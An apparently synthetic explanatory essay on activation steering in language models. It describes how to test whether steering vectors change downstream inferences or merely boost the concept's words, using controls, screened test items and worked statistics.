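# Testing activation steering by its effects on unmentioned downstream inferences

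## What does it mean to steer a model, and why is hearing the concept's words not enough?

Activation steering techniques change what a language model does by editing its internal state while it runs. They alter a vector of numbers partway through the computation and leave the model's weights and the prompt unchanged. Researchers use steering to push a model towards a topic, a mood, a refusal or a belief. They also use it to find out what a vector represents. If adding the vector makes the model behave as though some concept were present, that looks like evidence that the vector stands for the concept.

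If a model steered towards weddings starts talking about weddings, it may be computing with the idea of a wedding, or the steering may have done little more than make the word "wedding" more likely. One way to tell which is to look for effects that share no vocabulary with the steered concept, such as an answer, a plan or a recommendation that makes sense only if the concept holds.

### From tokens to word probabilities

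The language models in question are transformers. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model begins by looking up a vector for each one. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, that vector has 1,600 numbers. A stack of layers then works on the vectors. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens (in these models, only from earlier ones), and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each computes something and adds it on:

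new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

After the last layer, a final map turns the activation at the last position into a prediction. The map is a matrix W with one row for each token z in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the activation h gives that token a score, its logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

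logit(z) = W_z · h

p(z) = exp(logit(z)) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

A sampling step picks a token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. So every word the model writes becomes part of its input.

A researcher can apply W to activations from before the last layer, or to a direction. The logit lens applies it to an intermediate activation and returns a ranked list of words. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to produce directions from written descriptions of concepts, then applied the output matrix to those directions. A Chinese description naming the *Tao Te Ching* gave a direction whose top words were "ethical", "moral" and "ethics", in several spellings. A description of business and finance gave "investment", "asset" and "financial". A direction meant to represent a concept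 can therefore look much like a list of words when read through the output matrix.

### The steering rule

Steering adds a vector v to an activation h, at a strength α:

h' = h + αv

The computation then carries on from h' as if nothing had happened. The vector v usually comes from a comparison of texts. One collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, runs the model on both, records the activations and subtracts the averages:

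v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference in means as a widely used estimator. The number of texts varies widely. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) follows a protocol with five prompt pairs and a hundred questions, giving 500 differences per layer.

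The remaining settings are the layer, the position and the strength. The layer is the depth at which the vector is added. Turner and colleagues found the middle layers most effective, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a layer about two-thirds of the way up. The position is the token or tokens whose activations receive the vector. *Steering Awareness* uses the last token of the prompt, and some other work uses every token. The strength, α, sets how far the activation moves. If α is too small, the intended behaviour does not appear, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues rescale their mean-difference vectors to length one, whereas *Steering Awareness* leaves each vector at its natural length, so their values of α are not directly comparable.

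The recipe has a weakness, which is that the average difference between two sets of texts contains everything that differs between them, including the words. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format as well as in the concept, and that the vector may pick up those artefacts. Some recipes include the concept's word on purpose. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) told the model that wrote the positive texts for their metaphor and profession vectors to use the concept's own word, not merely imply the concept.

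Leaving the target word out of the prompts does not obviously help. Wang and colleagues built their vectors from clue lists that never name the target, contrasting "money, finance, teller, account" for BANK with "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for TREASURY. But the prompt asks the model to guess the word, and they record the activation at the final token, when the model is about to write "bank".

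### Two hypotheses

Steering may work by making the concept's own words, or words associated with them, more probable. This is the word insertion hypothesis. Under the semantic uptake hypothesis, the model's later computation uses the meaning of the steered concept to infer its consequences.

The arithmetic makes word insertion easy to picture. If one adds v just before the final map, the new logits are

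W_z · (h + αv) = W_z · h + α (W_z · v)

and each token's score simply moves by a fixed amount, α(W_z · v). (Real models also rescale the vector at this point, which complicates the sum without changing the idea.) Tokens whose rows of W point the same way as v gain, the others lose, and no reasoning takes place. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified transformer of just this form. In their theory a concept *is* a set of vocabulary tokens, and steering succeeds when those tokens become likelier. They prove that as α grows most tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall, with tokens outside the target concept peaking at a lower strength than tokens inside it, and they report that the predicted patterns hold in eleven language models.

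That is reasonable support for a word-level description of how steering affects the next token. But the theory cannot explain uptake, because it defines a concept only by its words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that abstract concepts rarely map to well-defined sets of tokens.

A vector added at a middle layer can affect the output by two routes. Part of it travels up the residual stream to the final map and moves the logits much as described above. Every later layer also reads the altered stream and may compute something different as a result. Semantic uptake is a claim about this second route. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) leans toward this view, modelling steering as a change in the probability that the model assigns to a latent concept, though it also acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works.

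The hypotheses are compatible, since one vector can make the word "wedding" more likely and also make the model plan for a wedding. They differ on whether steering has any effect beyond making the words more likely.

In an invented example, a user writes, "I need to get from Lyon to Barcelona next month. How should I travel?" The message doesn't mention money. A researcher adds a vector to the model's activations that is meant to represent that this user is short of money. Without steering, the model recommends the direct high-speed train on a Friday evening.

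If the vector only inserts words, the reply should use more words about thrift without changing its advice, for example "A cheap and affordable choice is the direct high-speed train on Friday evening, and first class is worth it." If the concept also affects what the model recommends, the advice should change, as in "Take the night coach, leave on the Tuesday, and pack sandwiches." The second reply contains no word for money, price or poverty, but it is the one with advice suited to a poor user.

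Many real replies would fall in between. For example, "Since you are on a tight budget, take the night coach" has both the concept's words and the changed advice, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems. Once the model has written "budget", the word becomes part of its input, and any competent model would go on to suggest a coach, steered or not, so the vector may have produced only that one word.

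### What the usual score measures

Early work measured steering by counting words. Turner and colleagues tested a wedding vector in GPT-2-XL by checking the model's completions for nine terms, including "wedding" and "honeymoon". With steering at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained at least one of the terms, compared with roughly 2% without steering. They also compared token probabilities on ordinary web text, where the tokens that gained most were mainly wedding-related. These results show that steering inserts related words, but not whether it has any other effect.

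Most current work hands the job to a second language model, the judge. The AxBench procedure is the common template. For each concept, Wu and colleagues take ten everyday instructions, generate steered replies at a range of strengths, and have the judge rate each reply from 0 to 2 on three scales: whether the concept is there (C), whether the reply relates to the instruction (I), and whether it reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

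overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which falls to zero if any one scale does. They choose the best strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

Under the concept prompt, the judge points out references to the concept in the text and rates how well the text incorporates it, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". The fluency scale exists because, as Wu and colleagues note, a model can otherwise score well by producing fragments related to the concept and the instruction. The scale catches incoherent text, but a fluent sentence that merely contains the right adjective can still pass.

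The "cheap and affordable" train reply is fluent and on topic. Under this scoring, it loses no marks for its unchanged advice, because the instruction scale measures only whether a reply is on topic. If the judge finds the mention of thrift slight, the marks are 1, 2 and 2 and the overall score is 1.5. If the judge finds it natural, the reply gets a perfect 2. The reply about the night coach on Tuesday best distinguishes the hypotheses, but it is the most at risk of failing. A judge looking for references to a lack of money may find none and give C = 0, which would make the overall score zero. A reply that showed uptake and also used the concept's words would score well, as would one that only used the words.

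One of the sample outputs that Wu and colleagues publish shows something similar. The instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. Steering with a direction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many candidate features) produced a reply that began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the energy of the participants, as if natural selection were a conference. A model simply prompted to be positive gave a cheerful and accurate account of birds and beaks, and both replies got a concept score of 1.

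Later rubrics vary the wording more than the idea:

- *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives 1 when the reply mentions the concept and 2 when it clearly incorporates it.
- Cowley and colleagues look for engagement with the concept "in any visible form", with 1 for a passing mention and 2 if the concept is a central or recurring feature. For temperatures they add a check without a judge, which is whether the target number appears in the text.
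- *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) counts steering as successful when the concept is present and the reply stays coherent and relevant.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) allows for a concept expressed without the exact words of its label, which lets in paraphrases but still asks how strongly the concept appears in the text.

The broadest recent evaluation uses the same measure of success. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 methods on 15 metrics. Only one metric measures whether steering achieved its aim, using a judge's 0–2 rating of how clearly the reply expresses the concept. The rest cover damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, among other things, and how well the effect survives in other languages or with smaller training sets. They conclude that no activation steering method beats a good prompt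 without greater side effects, which is useful to anyone choosing a method. But because they rank methods by visible expression, a method could rise in the ranking just by inserting words related to the concept.

Wang and colleagues tried to address this problem in the judge's prompt. Their judge compares the unsteered and steered continuations side by side and is told to look for a genuine semantic shift, with the instruction "Do not reward the Steered continuation merely for mentioning the target word once." This is the strictest of these prompts, yet three of the five sample completions the paper presents as clean steering differ from the unsteered text by only one noun. In the steered versions, public reserves go to the "bank for safekeeping" instead of the "treasury for safekeeping", a student books a private teacher instead of a tutor, and an ambulance takes a man to the nearest "clinic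 downtown" after a crash instead of the nearest "hospital downtown".

The ambulance sample is the most telling because the steered model changed the noun and nothing around it, though everything else in the sentence calls for a hospital. AutoLexSteer is primarily a method for steering words, and by that standard the vector worked. The other two samples do change further along, as when travellers rush into the busy "airport to catch their flight" instead of the "station to find their platform". But a model that has just written "airport" can produce "flight" without any steering.

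A better judge probably wouldn't fix this, because the two hypotheses look alike in the text being judged. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against three human annotators on 200 items and found 87% agreement with the majority verdict, counting any score of 1 or more as a success. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people would, but the annotators read the same text, so their agreement doesn't show which hypothesis is correct.

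Researchers nonetheless rely heavily on the score. Cowley and colleagues, for example, reason that if adding a vector makes the desired concept appear in the output, one can be confident that the vector accurately represents that concept. But the concept's appearance is equally consistent with a vector that only makes the model produce the word.

### Unmentioned downstream inferences

An unmentioned downstream inference is a consequence of the steered concept that shares no words with the concept and is not supplied by the prompt. In the travel case, leaving on a Tuesday is such a consequence. Several weaker effects are easy to confuse with this kind of inference, and the invented replies below show the difference.

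| Output | Invented reply | Expected from word insertion? | Expected from semantic uptake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | "A cheap choice is the direct train on Friday." | Yes | Possible, but not required |
| Paraphrase | "With funds this tight, the direct train on Friday is best." | Yes, if near-synonyms rise too | Possible, but not required |
| Topical association | "Take the direct train on Friday. Coupons and payday loans are popular." | Yes, through neighbouring words | Not in particular |
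| Unmentioned downstream inference | "Take the night coach on Tuesday and pack sandwiches." | No clear reason to expect it | Yes |

A model can mention a concept, paraphrase it or bring up associated topics without having to infer anything. A mention uses the concept's own words. A paraphrase uses other words, so it will pass a filter that bans "cheap" and "money", and the AxBench readouts above show how readily a single direction promotes many near-synonyms. A topical association brings in things that often appear with the concept in ordinary text, whether or not they help this user with this question.

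To infer that a poor user should travel on Tuesday, a model must combine the user's lack of money with the question about travel and the background fact that midweek fares tend to be lower. The word "Tuesday" is not itself about poverty. If the same user had asked which day to visit a museum with free entry, being poor would have given the model no reason to say Tuesday.

The boundary between a concept's words and its consequences is not perfectly sharp. "Coach" often appears near "cheap" in travel writing, so a vector that raises one may raise the other a little. Avoiding shared vocabulary is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A serious test also needs a vocabulary-matched control, which is a vector built to raise the same output words without the concept's other content. It also helps to choose consequences that depend on a fact not already associated with the concept's words. The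 Tuesday example meets this condition, but the coach example meets it only partly.

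## How is a test on unmentioned inferences built, step by step?

An experimenter writes questions whose answers depend on a concept the questions never mention, then asks the model these questions under several conditions. In one condition, a steering vector supplies the concept, and in another, the prompt states it. In the rest, the model gets either no vector or one that shouldn't carry the concept. Researchers have developed most parts of this test separately, some for purposes other than steering.

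### Two concepts and a question that separates them

The source concept is the one the model uses without steering, and the target concept is the one steering should replace it with. A question is useful only if its correct answer differs between them. For the journey from Lyon to Barcelona, the source might be a traveller with plenty of money and the target a traveller with little. "Should I leave on Tuesday or on Friday?" is a useful question because midweek fares tend to be lower, whereas "Which country is Barcelona in?" has the same answer for both travellers.

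The experimenter should write down both the old answer and the target answer before running the model. With only the target answer recorded, a miss could mean either that the model still gives the old answer or that the vector broke the computation.

For *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) had GPT-5.5 write 1,200 pairs of questions of this type as unfinished sentences. Each sentence describes a hidden concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. One example asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to identify the object as a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". Both sentences in a pair ask for the same property, so replacing one hidden concept with the other should make the model give the other sentence's answer.

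They also test every pair in both directions, which is worth copying. If any disturbance at all makes a model more likely to answer "Tuesday", steering from poor to rich will reveal this bias, because the correct answer in that direction is "Friday".

Gong and colleagues' descriptions imply the source concept, but questions about a user don't. The travel question leaves money out entirely, so the source concept is whatever the model assumes by default. The tester therefore has to check that the unsteered model answers "Friday" and rewrite the question if it doesn't.

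### A ladder of items

A good test also includes questions that are easier than its main questions, and some whose answers steering should not change. The items below are invented.

| Rung | Item | Source answer | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept | "In one word, how are my finances?" | "Comfortable" | "Poor" |
| Restating it | "Do I ignore the bill or count every penny?" | "Ignore the bill" | "Count every penny" |
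| One-step consequence | "I can leave on Tuesday or Friday. Which?" | "Friday" | "Tuesday" |
| Two-step consequence | "I can leave on Tuesday or Friday. My neighbour is at work from Monday to Wednesday. On the day you would choose, can she take my keys at home?" | "Yes" | "No" |
| Unrelated | "My dentist can see me on Tuesday or Friday. Which?" | No change expected | No change expected |

The number of steps in an item is the number of other facts the model must combine with the concept. The one-step item needs the fact about midweek fares, and the two-step item also needs the neighbour's working week. Half of the yes-or-no items should have "Yes" as their target answer, because steering might make the model favour "No" for reasons unrelated to the inference.

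The dentist question offers the same two days as the travel question, but being poor gives no reason to prefer either. If steering pushes that answer towards "Tuesday" as well, the vector is probably favouring the word, and the travel result becomes suspect. (A stricter version keeps the travel question and adds context that cancels the inference.)

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a similar ladder to test how deeply a model holds a false fact they have implanted, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They ask the model about the fact directly and set it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also ask about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the fact, and request rough estimates that depend on it indirectly. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on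 how hot they run.

In their results, direct edits to the model's weights often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Success on one rung therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, which is a good reason to report each rung separately. If steering works by word insertion, its effects should be large on naming and restating and small on the rungs below. If it works by semantic uptake, effects should also appear further down, though they may shrink as steps accumulate. A model that has been told the concept may also do worse on longer chains, so it is fairest to compare it with the steered model on the same rung.

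### Screening the answers

Screening removes items that a boost to certain words could win. It starts with the concept's own words and their stems. Gong and colleagues report that an exact search, ignoring capitals, found no complete concept name in its own prompt. That rules out copying, which was its purpose, but an exact search for "affordable" would miss "afford". (They also told GPT-5.5 to avoid aliases and telltale fragments, and inspected the results.)

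The next step is to remove synonyms. When Wang and colleagues built the clue lists behind their vectors, they dropped any clue that scored above 0.7 for similarity to the source or target word in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. They then had GPT-4o check for leaks that the rule had missed. Together with two further filters, these checks cut 500 candidate pairs of lists to about 130. Similar filters would probably remove much of a first draft of test items.

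Words closely associated with the concept are harder to filter out, because WordNet similarity mainly reflects how words are placed in a hierarchy of kinds. The filter therefore keeps "teller" and "mortgage" as clues for BANK. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep such words because a clue has to hint at its target, but a word like that would spoil a test item if it were the answer. One remedy is to ask the unsteered model many times for words it associates with the concept, and drop any test answer that appears among them, as "coach" might for poverty.

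The last screen applies the logit lens to the steering vector v to list the words that v favours directly. One way to do this, from *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), is to compute the cosine similarity between the vector and every token's row of the output matrix W, take the top 50 tokens, and have another model translate and group them. Translation matters because the list can be multilingual. For example, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports words for caution in English and other languages at the top of the list for a safe-behaviour vector.

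An unreadable list does not show that an item is safe to use, though. The vectors for other tasks in that paper had no interpretable reading. *SV-Detect* (2026), which applies the lens to vectors for detecting machine-written text, warns that readings at any single layer are noisy and relies only on patterns that recur across layers. For screening, it is safer to drop an answer that ranks high at even one layer near the one in use.

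The list predicts the effects of steering well enough to be a useful screen, but it will miss some of them. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared the weight that a steering direction gives to a token through the output matrix with the rise in that token's probability after steering, and found rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.84 in three models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose lens words match the words they promote appear mostly in later layers. For a vector in a middle layer, one should therefore also steer on unrelated text and record which words become more likely, as Turner and colleagues did with their wedding vector.

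What matters for an item is the balance between its two answers. If t is the target answer, s the source answer and α the steering strength, the part of the vector that travels straight to the output changes the gap between their logits by

direct push = α (W_t · v − W_s · v)

again ignoring the model's final rescaling. An item with a positive direct push favours "Tuesday" over "Friday" before any later layer has done anything with the vector. Dropping such items leaves a set on which the direct route gives the target no advantage. Later layers could still turn the vector into a boost for associated words, which is why the test needs a vocabulary-matched control even after careful screening.

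### Why the prompt needs screening too

Suppose the question were "Should I take the cheap coach or the fast train?" and the answer "The coach." The answer doesn't mention money, but the prompt already calls the coach cheap. A vector that only strengthens "cheap" could pass this item, because the model just has to pick the option with the matching label. Adding "Fares are lower on Tuesdays" to the other question causes a similar problem, because the model no longer has to recall that fact and the vector can act on the phrase instead.

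A prompt can also hint at the concept. If the user mentions sleeping in a hostel dormitory, the model may answer "Tuesday" without any steering, and then the item can't show an effect of steering.

The model's own reply needs the same check, since it feeds back into the input. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) gave models occupational roles, such as corporate lawyer, through either a prompt or a steering vector, and had a judge guess the role from the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 24.1% of the prompted answers named the role outright, while no steered answer did. On questions outside the role's field, the judge's rate of identifying the role was 31.6 percentage points lower for steered answers than for prompted ones. When the researchers kept only questions where neither answer named the role, the gap shrank to 10.3 points.

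A simple precaution is to require the model to give its answer first, in one or two words. If a task needs a longer reply, researchers can mark every reply in which a screened word appears before the decision and report the results with and without those replies.

### Fixing the layer and the strength

A tester who tries thirty layers at ten strengths will find a combination that looks good by luck, so the tester should choose the settings on one set of items and report results on another. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses 128 pairs of examples per behaviour to build the vector, 32 to choose settings and 32 for the final test. In a test of inferences, all variants of a template should go in the same set, because two questions that differ only in the name of a city are nearly identical.

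The content of the tuning items also matters, because naming items, though easy to score, will favour settings that are good at inserting words. Billa measured steering by the rise in the probability of a chosen next word. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering towards factual answers had no effect at the middle layer and worked only at late ones, around layer 22. Adding a vector that late leaves the model few layers in which to work out a consequence.

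*MicroLens* (2026) shows how narrow the useful range of layers can be. In an antonym task on Gemma-3-4B-it, replacing the internal representation of "undue" with that of "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. From layer 21, information about the original word had already passed to later tokens, so changing it made no difference. For another word pair, no layer worked. Those edits changed a single token position, and a vector added at every position may work at more layers. Even so, a null result at a layer chosen for naming could mean that the layer was too late, so the tuning set should consist of consequence items.

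Sampedro Mazon and colleagues choose the steering strength by a sensible rule that they fixed before seeing the results. They take the most successful strength that keeps the answers' average coherence above a set floor.

### Running the conditions

All the test items then go through the same five conditions.

| Condition | In the travel example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | The question alone | How often the model gives the target answer anyway |
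| Concept stated | "I'm short of money" added to the prompt | Whether the model can draw the inference at all (the ceiling) |
| Steered | The vector for a user short of money | The effect under test |
| Random vector | A random direction of equal size, at the same layer and positions | The effect of disturbing the model |
| Vocabulary-matched control | A vector that raises "cheap", "budget" and similar words as much as the steering vector does | The effect of the words without the concept's other content |

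The ceiling is necessary because a model that doesn't know about midweek fares will fail the item however well the steering works. It should be based on a strong statement of the concept, since a weak one lowers the ceiling and makes steering look better by comparison. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each implanted fact and reported results for the best one, chosen on a separate evaluation.

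Stating a concept in the prompt still differs from steering towards it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept marked facts in their prompts. On practical tasks, these models cited the prompt far more often than models trained on the facts directly. Similarly, a prompted travel reply may begin "Since you're short of money" and then build on that statement. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses another type of ceiling, in which replacing the model's whole internal state produces every target answer. This checks that the intervention works, but the copied state may already contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model can infer it.

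A random vector of equal size usually means one of equal length, and *Steering Awareness* likewise rescales its vectors to a common length when it compares ways of building them. But equal length does not guarantee equal disturbance. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) explains that the same coefficient can turn one token's activation much further than another's, and change its length by a different amount, depending on where the activation started. An easy safeguard is to use several random vectors and record how far each one turns the activations and how much it changes their length.

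The study of occupational roles is a good published example of such a comparison and includes four of these five conditions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built each vector by subtracting a model's activations under its default prompt from its activations under a role prompt, on the same questions. They then tested each of six roles on 90 questions, five sixths of them outside the role's field, for a total of 540 answers per condition. An answer succeeded if a judge rated it fully in role and coherent.

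In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at a sampling temperature of 1.0, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. The role prompt scored 2.6 points higher than steering, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A random direction of the same size scored 2.4 points above the unsteered model, also indistinguishable from zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much harder to steer, gaining at most 7.0 points. The remaining condition adds the vector to the role prompt. This often gives the strongest role expression, which is useful to developers, but it does not help separate words from meaning.

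The study has no vocabulary-matched control, but it has two checks on whether the effect is specific to the steered role. In the same Qwen setting, success on the steered role's own rubric rose 24.7 points more than the average rise on the other five, and a judge picked the right role from six for 36.9% of steered answers, against 17.0% of unsteered ones. These checks make a general change of style an unlikely explanation. They are much weaker evidence against word insertion, because legal vocabulary is also specific to lawyers. The missing control is not a flaw in the study, which was designed to measure role expression and not to separate the two hypotheses.

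### Scoring the answers

Each answer is a target answer, a source answer or something else, and all three kinds should count toward the total. Slocum and colleagues' judge skips a question when the reply is ambiguous, which is reasonable for their purpose but here would hide cases in which the vector damaged the reply. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* has an example that belongs in the third category. When the internal concept was Denmark, the answer to a question about the country's airport code was "CPH". After the intervention changed the concept to Jamaica, the model answered "SIN" instead of the correct "KIN".

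Counting answers misses smaller movements, so it helps to have a continuous measure as well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the difference between the logits of two answers, with and without steering. In terms of probabilities, this gives the log-odds shift:

shift = log[p(t) / p(s)] with steering − log[p(t) / p(s)] without steering

For single-token answers, each log-odds term is just logit(t) − logit(s), because the sum under both probabilities cancels. Suppose that steering takes "Tuesday" from 0.10 to 0.35 and "Friday" from 0.60 to 0.35. The log-odds go from log(1/6), about −1.79, to 0, a shift of +1.79. (Answers of several tokens need the product of their token probabilities, and the two answers should be of similar length.)

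The shift can mislead if reported alone. If "Tuesday" stays at 0.10 and "Friday" drops to 0.10, the shift is again +1.79, even though the target answer is no more likely than before. Gong and colleagues found this pattern when they deleted the source concept without adding the target. The source answer stayed among the model's ten likeliest words in only 30% to 43% of trials, depending on the model and method, compared with about 90% or more under random directions. But the target answer reached the top ten in only about 4% to 5% of trials. The results should therefore include both probabilities. They should also include the spread across items because, as Braun stresses, a vector that works on average can have no effect on some questions or shift the answers in the wrong direction.

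The five conditions also allow a summary score. Let S be the number of target answers under steering, V the number under the vocabulary-matched control, and P the number when the prompt states the concept. Then

normalised uptake = (S − V) / (P − V)

A score of 0 means steering did no better than the control, and 1 means it did as well as stating the concept. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It becomes unstable when P is close to V, because the items then barely distinguish the ceiling from the control.

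### An invented example

Suppose that a test has 40 consequence items and the model gives these numbers of target answers. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Target answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3 |
| Random vector | 4 |
| Vocabulary-matched control | 9 |
| Steered | 22 |
| Concept stated in the prompt | 34 |

The normalised uptake is

(22 − 9) / (34 − 9) = 13 / 25 = 0.52

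If the random vector replaced the vocabulary-matched control, the score would be (22 − 4) / (34 − 4) = 0.60. The score changes because the vocabulary-matched control scored on five more items than the random vector, presumably because of its vocabulary.

Because every item went through every condition, the right significance test compares steering and the control item by item. Say that both gave the target answer on 7 items and neither did on 16. Steering alone won 15, and the control alone won 2. An exact McNemar test ignores the ties and looks at the remaining 17. If steering were no better than the control, each of these would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 2, in either direction, is

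p = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136) / 2^17 ≈ 0.002

Chance variation among the items is therefore a poor explanation of the difference, and steering had an effect on these questions that the control did not. This is evidence for semantic uptake if the control matches the vector's effect on words. If the control misses some of the words that the vector makes more likely, those words could account for part of the 13-item advantage, and a significance test would not detect this.

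The 0.52 is also imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.80, even if we treat the 25 items between control and ceiling as fixed. The figure means that steering closed about half of the gap on this set of items, not that the model took up half of the concept. A different mix of one-step and two-step questions could give a different figure.

The McNemar test also assumes that the 40 items are independent. If they are eight versions of each of five questions, the p-value greatly overstates the evidence. All 40 items concern one concept, one steering vector and one model, so the result is weak evidence about steering in general. To draw a general conclusion, the experimenter would have to repeat the whole procedure with many concepts and count each concept, rather than each question, as one observation.

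## How can the effect be told apart from a boost to particular words?

A vector can outperform every random direction and still work only by making a few words more likely. A vocabulary-matched control should detect this, but building one requires deciding what counts as the same boost to the same words. Some experimenters replace the steering vector with the bare word, or with a second vector with the same word list. Others look for steering vectors with no readable word list, extract the vector from text in another language, or try one vector in two related models. Each approach tests a different version of word insertion, so a vector can pass one test and fail another.

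### Replacing the vector with a bare word

The simplest word-boost explanation is that adding a steering vector amounts to adding an extra word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a vector for anger in GPT-2-XL. They took the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, after twenty layers had processed each word, and added it back at layer 20 with a multiplier of 10. For the control, they took the difference between the two words' embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before any layer runs, and added that at layer 20 with the same multiplier.

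If the bare word were enough, both the normal steering vector and the one made from embeddings should make the model angry. With the normal vector, the model continued "I think you're" with a string of obscene insults. With the embedding vector, it produced a mild complaint that someone might be lying, and Turner and colleagues judged that vector's effect on anger to be very small at most.

Turner and colleagues then tried a vector taken from just before layer 2, after layers 0 and 1 had processed the words. Adding it at layer 20 made the completions noticeably angrier, though some samples were insults and others compliments. The effect was still weaker than with the normal vector. They concluded that layers 0 and 1 contribute substantially to making steering possible.

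Vector length may explain some of this. Turner and colleagues report that activations are much shorter in early layers than at layer 20, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2. Since every vector got the same multiplier, the bare embeddings were also the shortest vector added. These samples don't show how much of the improvement came from what the two layers computed and how much from the extra length. Rescaling all three vectors to the same length, and scoring many completions instead of reading a few, would help separate the two effects.

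In a second experiment with more data, Turner and colleagues compared their wedding vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On sentences about weddings, the two methods did about equally well: the vector cut perplexity to 0.875 of its usual value, and the extra word cut it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged at 0.994, while the extra word raised it to 1.132. The vector is therefore not equivalent to adding that word to the prompt.

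Neither experiment rules out word insertion at the output. Twenty layers of processing might turn "Anger" into a direction that promotes dozens of insults. Adding that direction would still be word insertion, even though adding the bare embedding fails.

Later work on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, supports the narrower point that having information about a word at a layer is not enough for steering to work there. Billa trained a simple classifier to separate prompts by their answer, and it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including the first. But steering at the early layers did not change the probability of the target answer.

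### Building a second vector with the same word list

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a control for boosts to particular output words. The study used vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Each prompt showed ten example pairs, such as hot and cold, followed by a new word.

To find where the model encodes the task, the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer made sense. Each attention step consists of many heads that work in parallel. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads out of 448 that did most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs. Adding it at layer 9 of 28 to prompts with no examples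 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

Through the output map, many of these vectors look like word lists. The top words for the country-to-capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and those for the past-tense vector included "received" and "changed". Todd and colleagues therefore asked whether the list alone could do the job. If D(v) is the distribution over words that the final map gives for the vector v, they searched for a copy

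v̂ = the vector x that minimises CE(Q, D(x))

where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between distributions, and Q is D(v), either in full or cut down to its 100 likeliest words. The copy boosts the listed words by the same amounts as the original but may differ from it in other ways. The fit was very close in every case. The table gives accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Copy matching the top 100 words | Copy matching all 50,000 words |
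|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The 100-word copies average 16.9%, against 52.2% for the originals. On four of the six tasks, they do about as badly as GPT-J with no vector. So for most tasks, a boost to the vector's most prominent words poorly explains its effect.

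Capitals are the exception. The prompt already names the country, so if the vector boosts capital cities in general, the model can pick the right one using its own associations. A test of inferences can fail in the same way if the prompt narrows the choice and the vector only has to supply a category.

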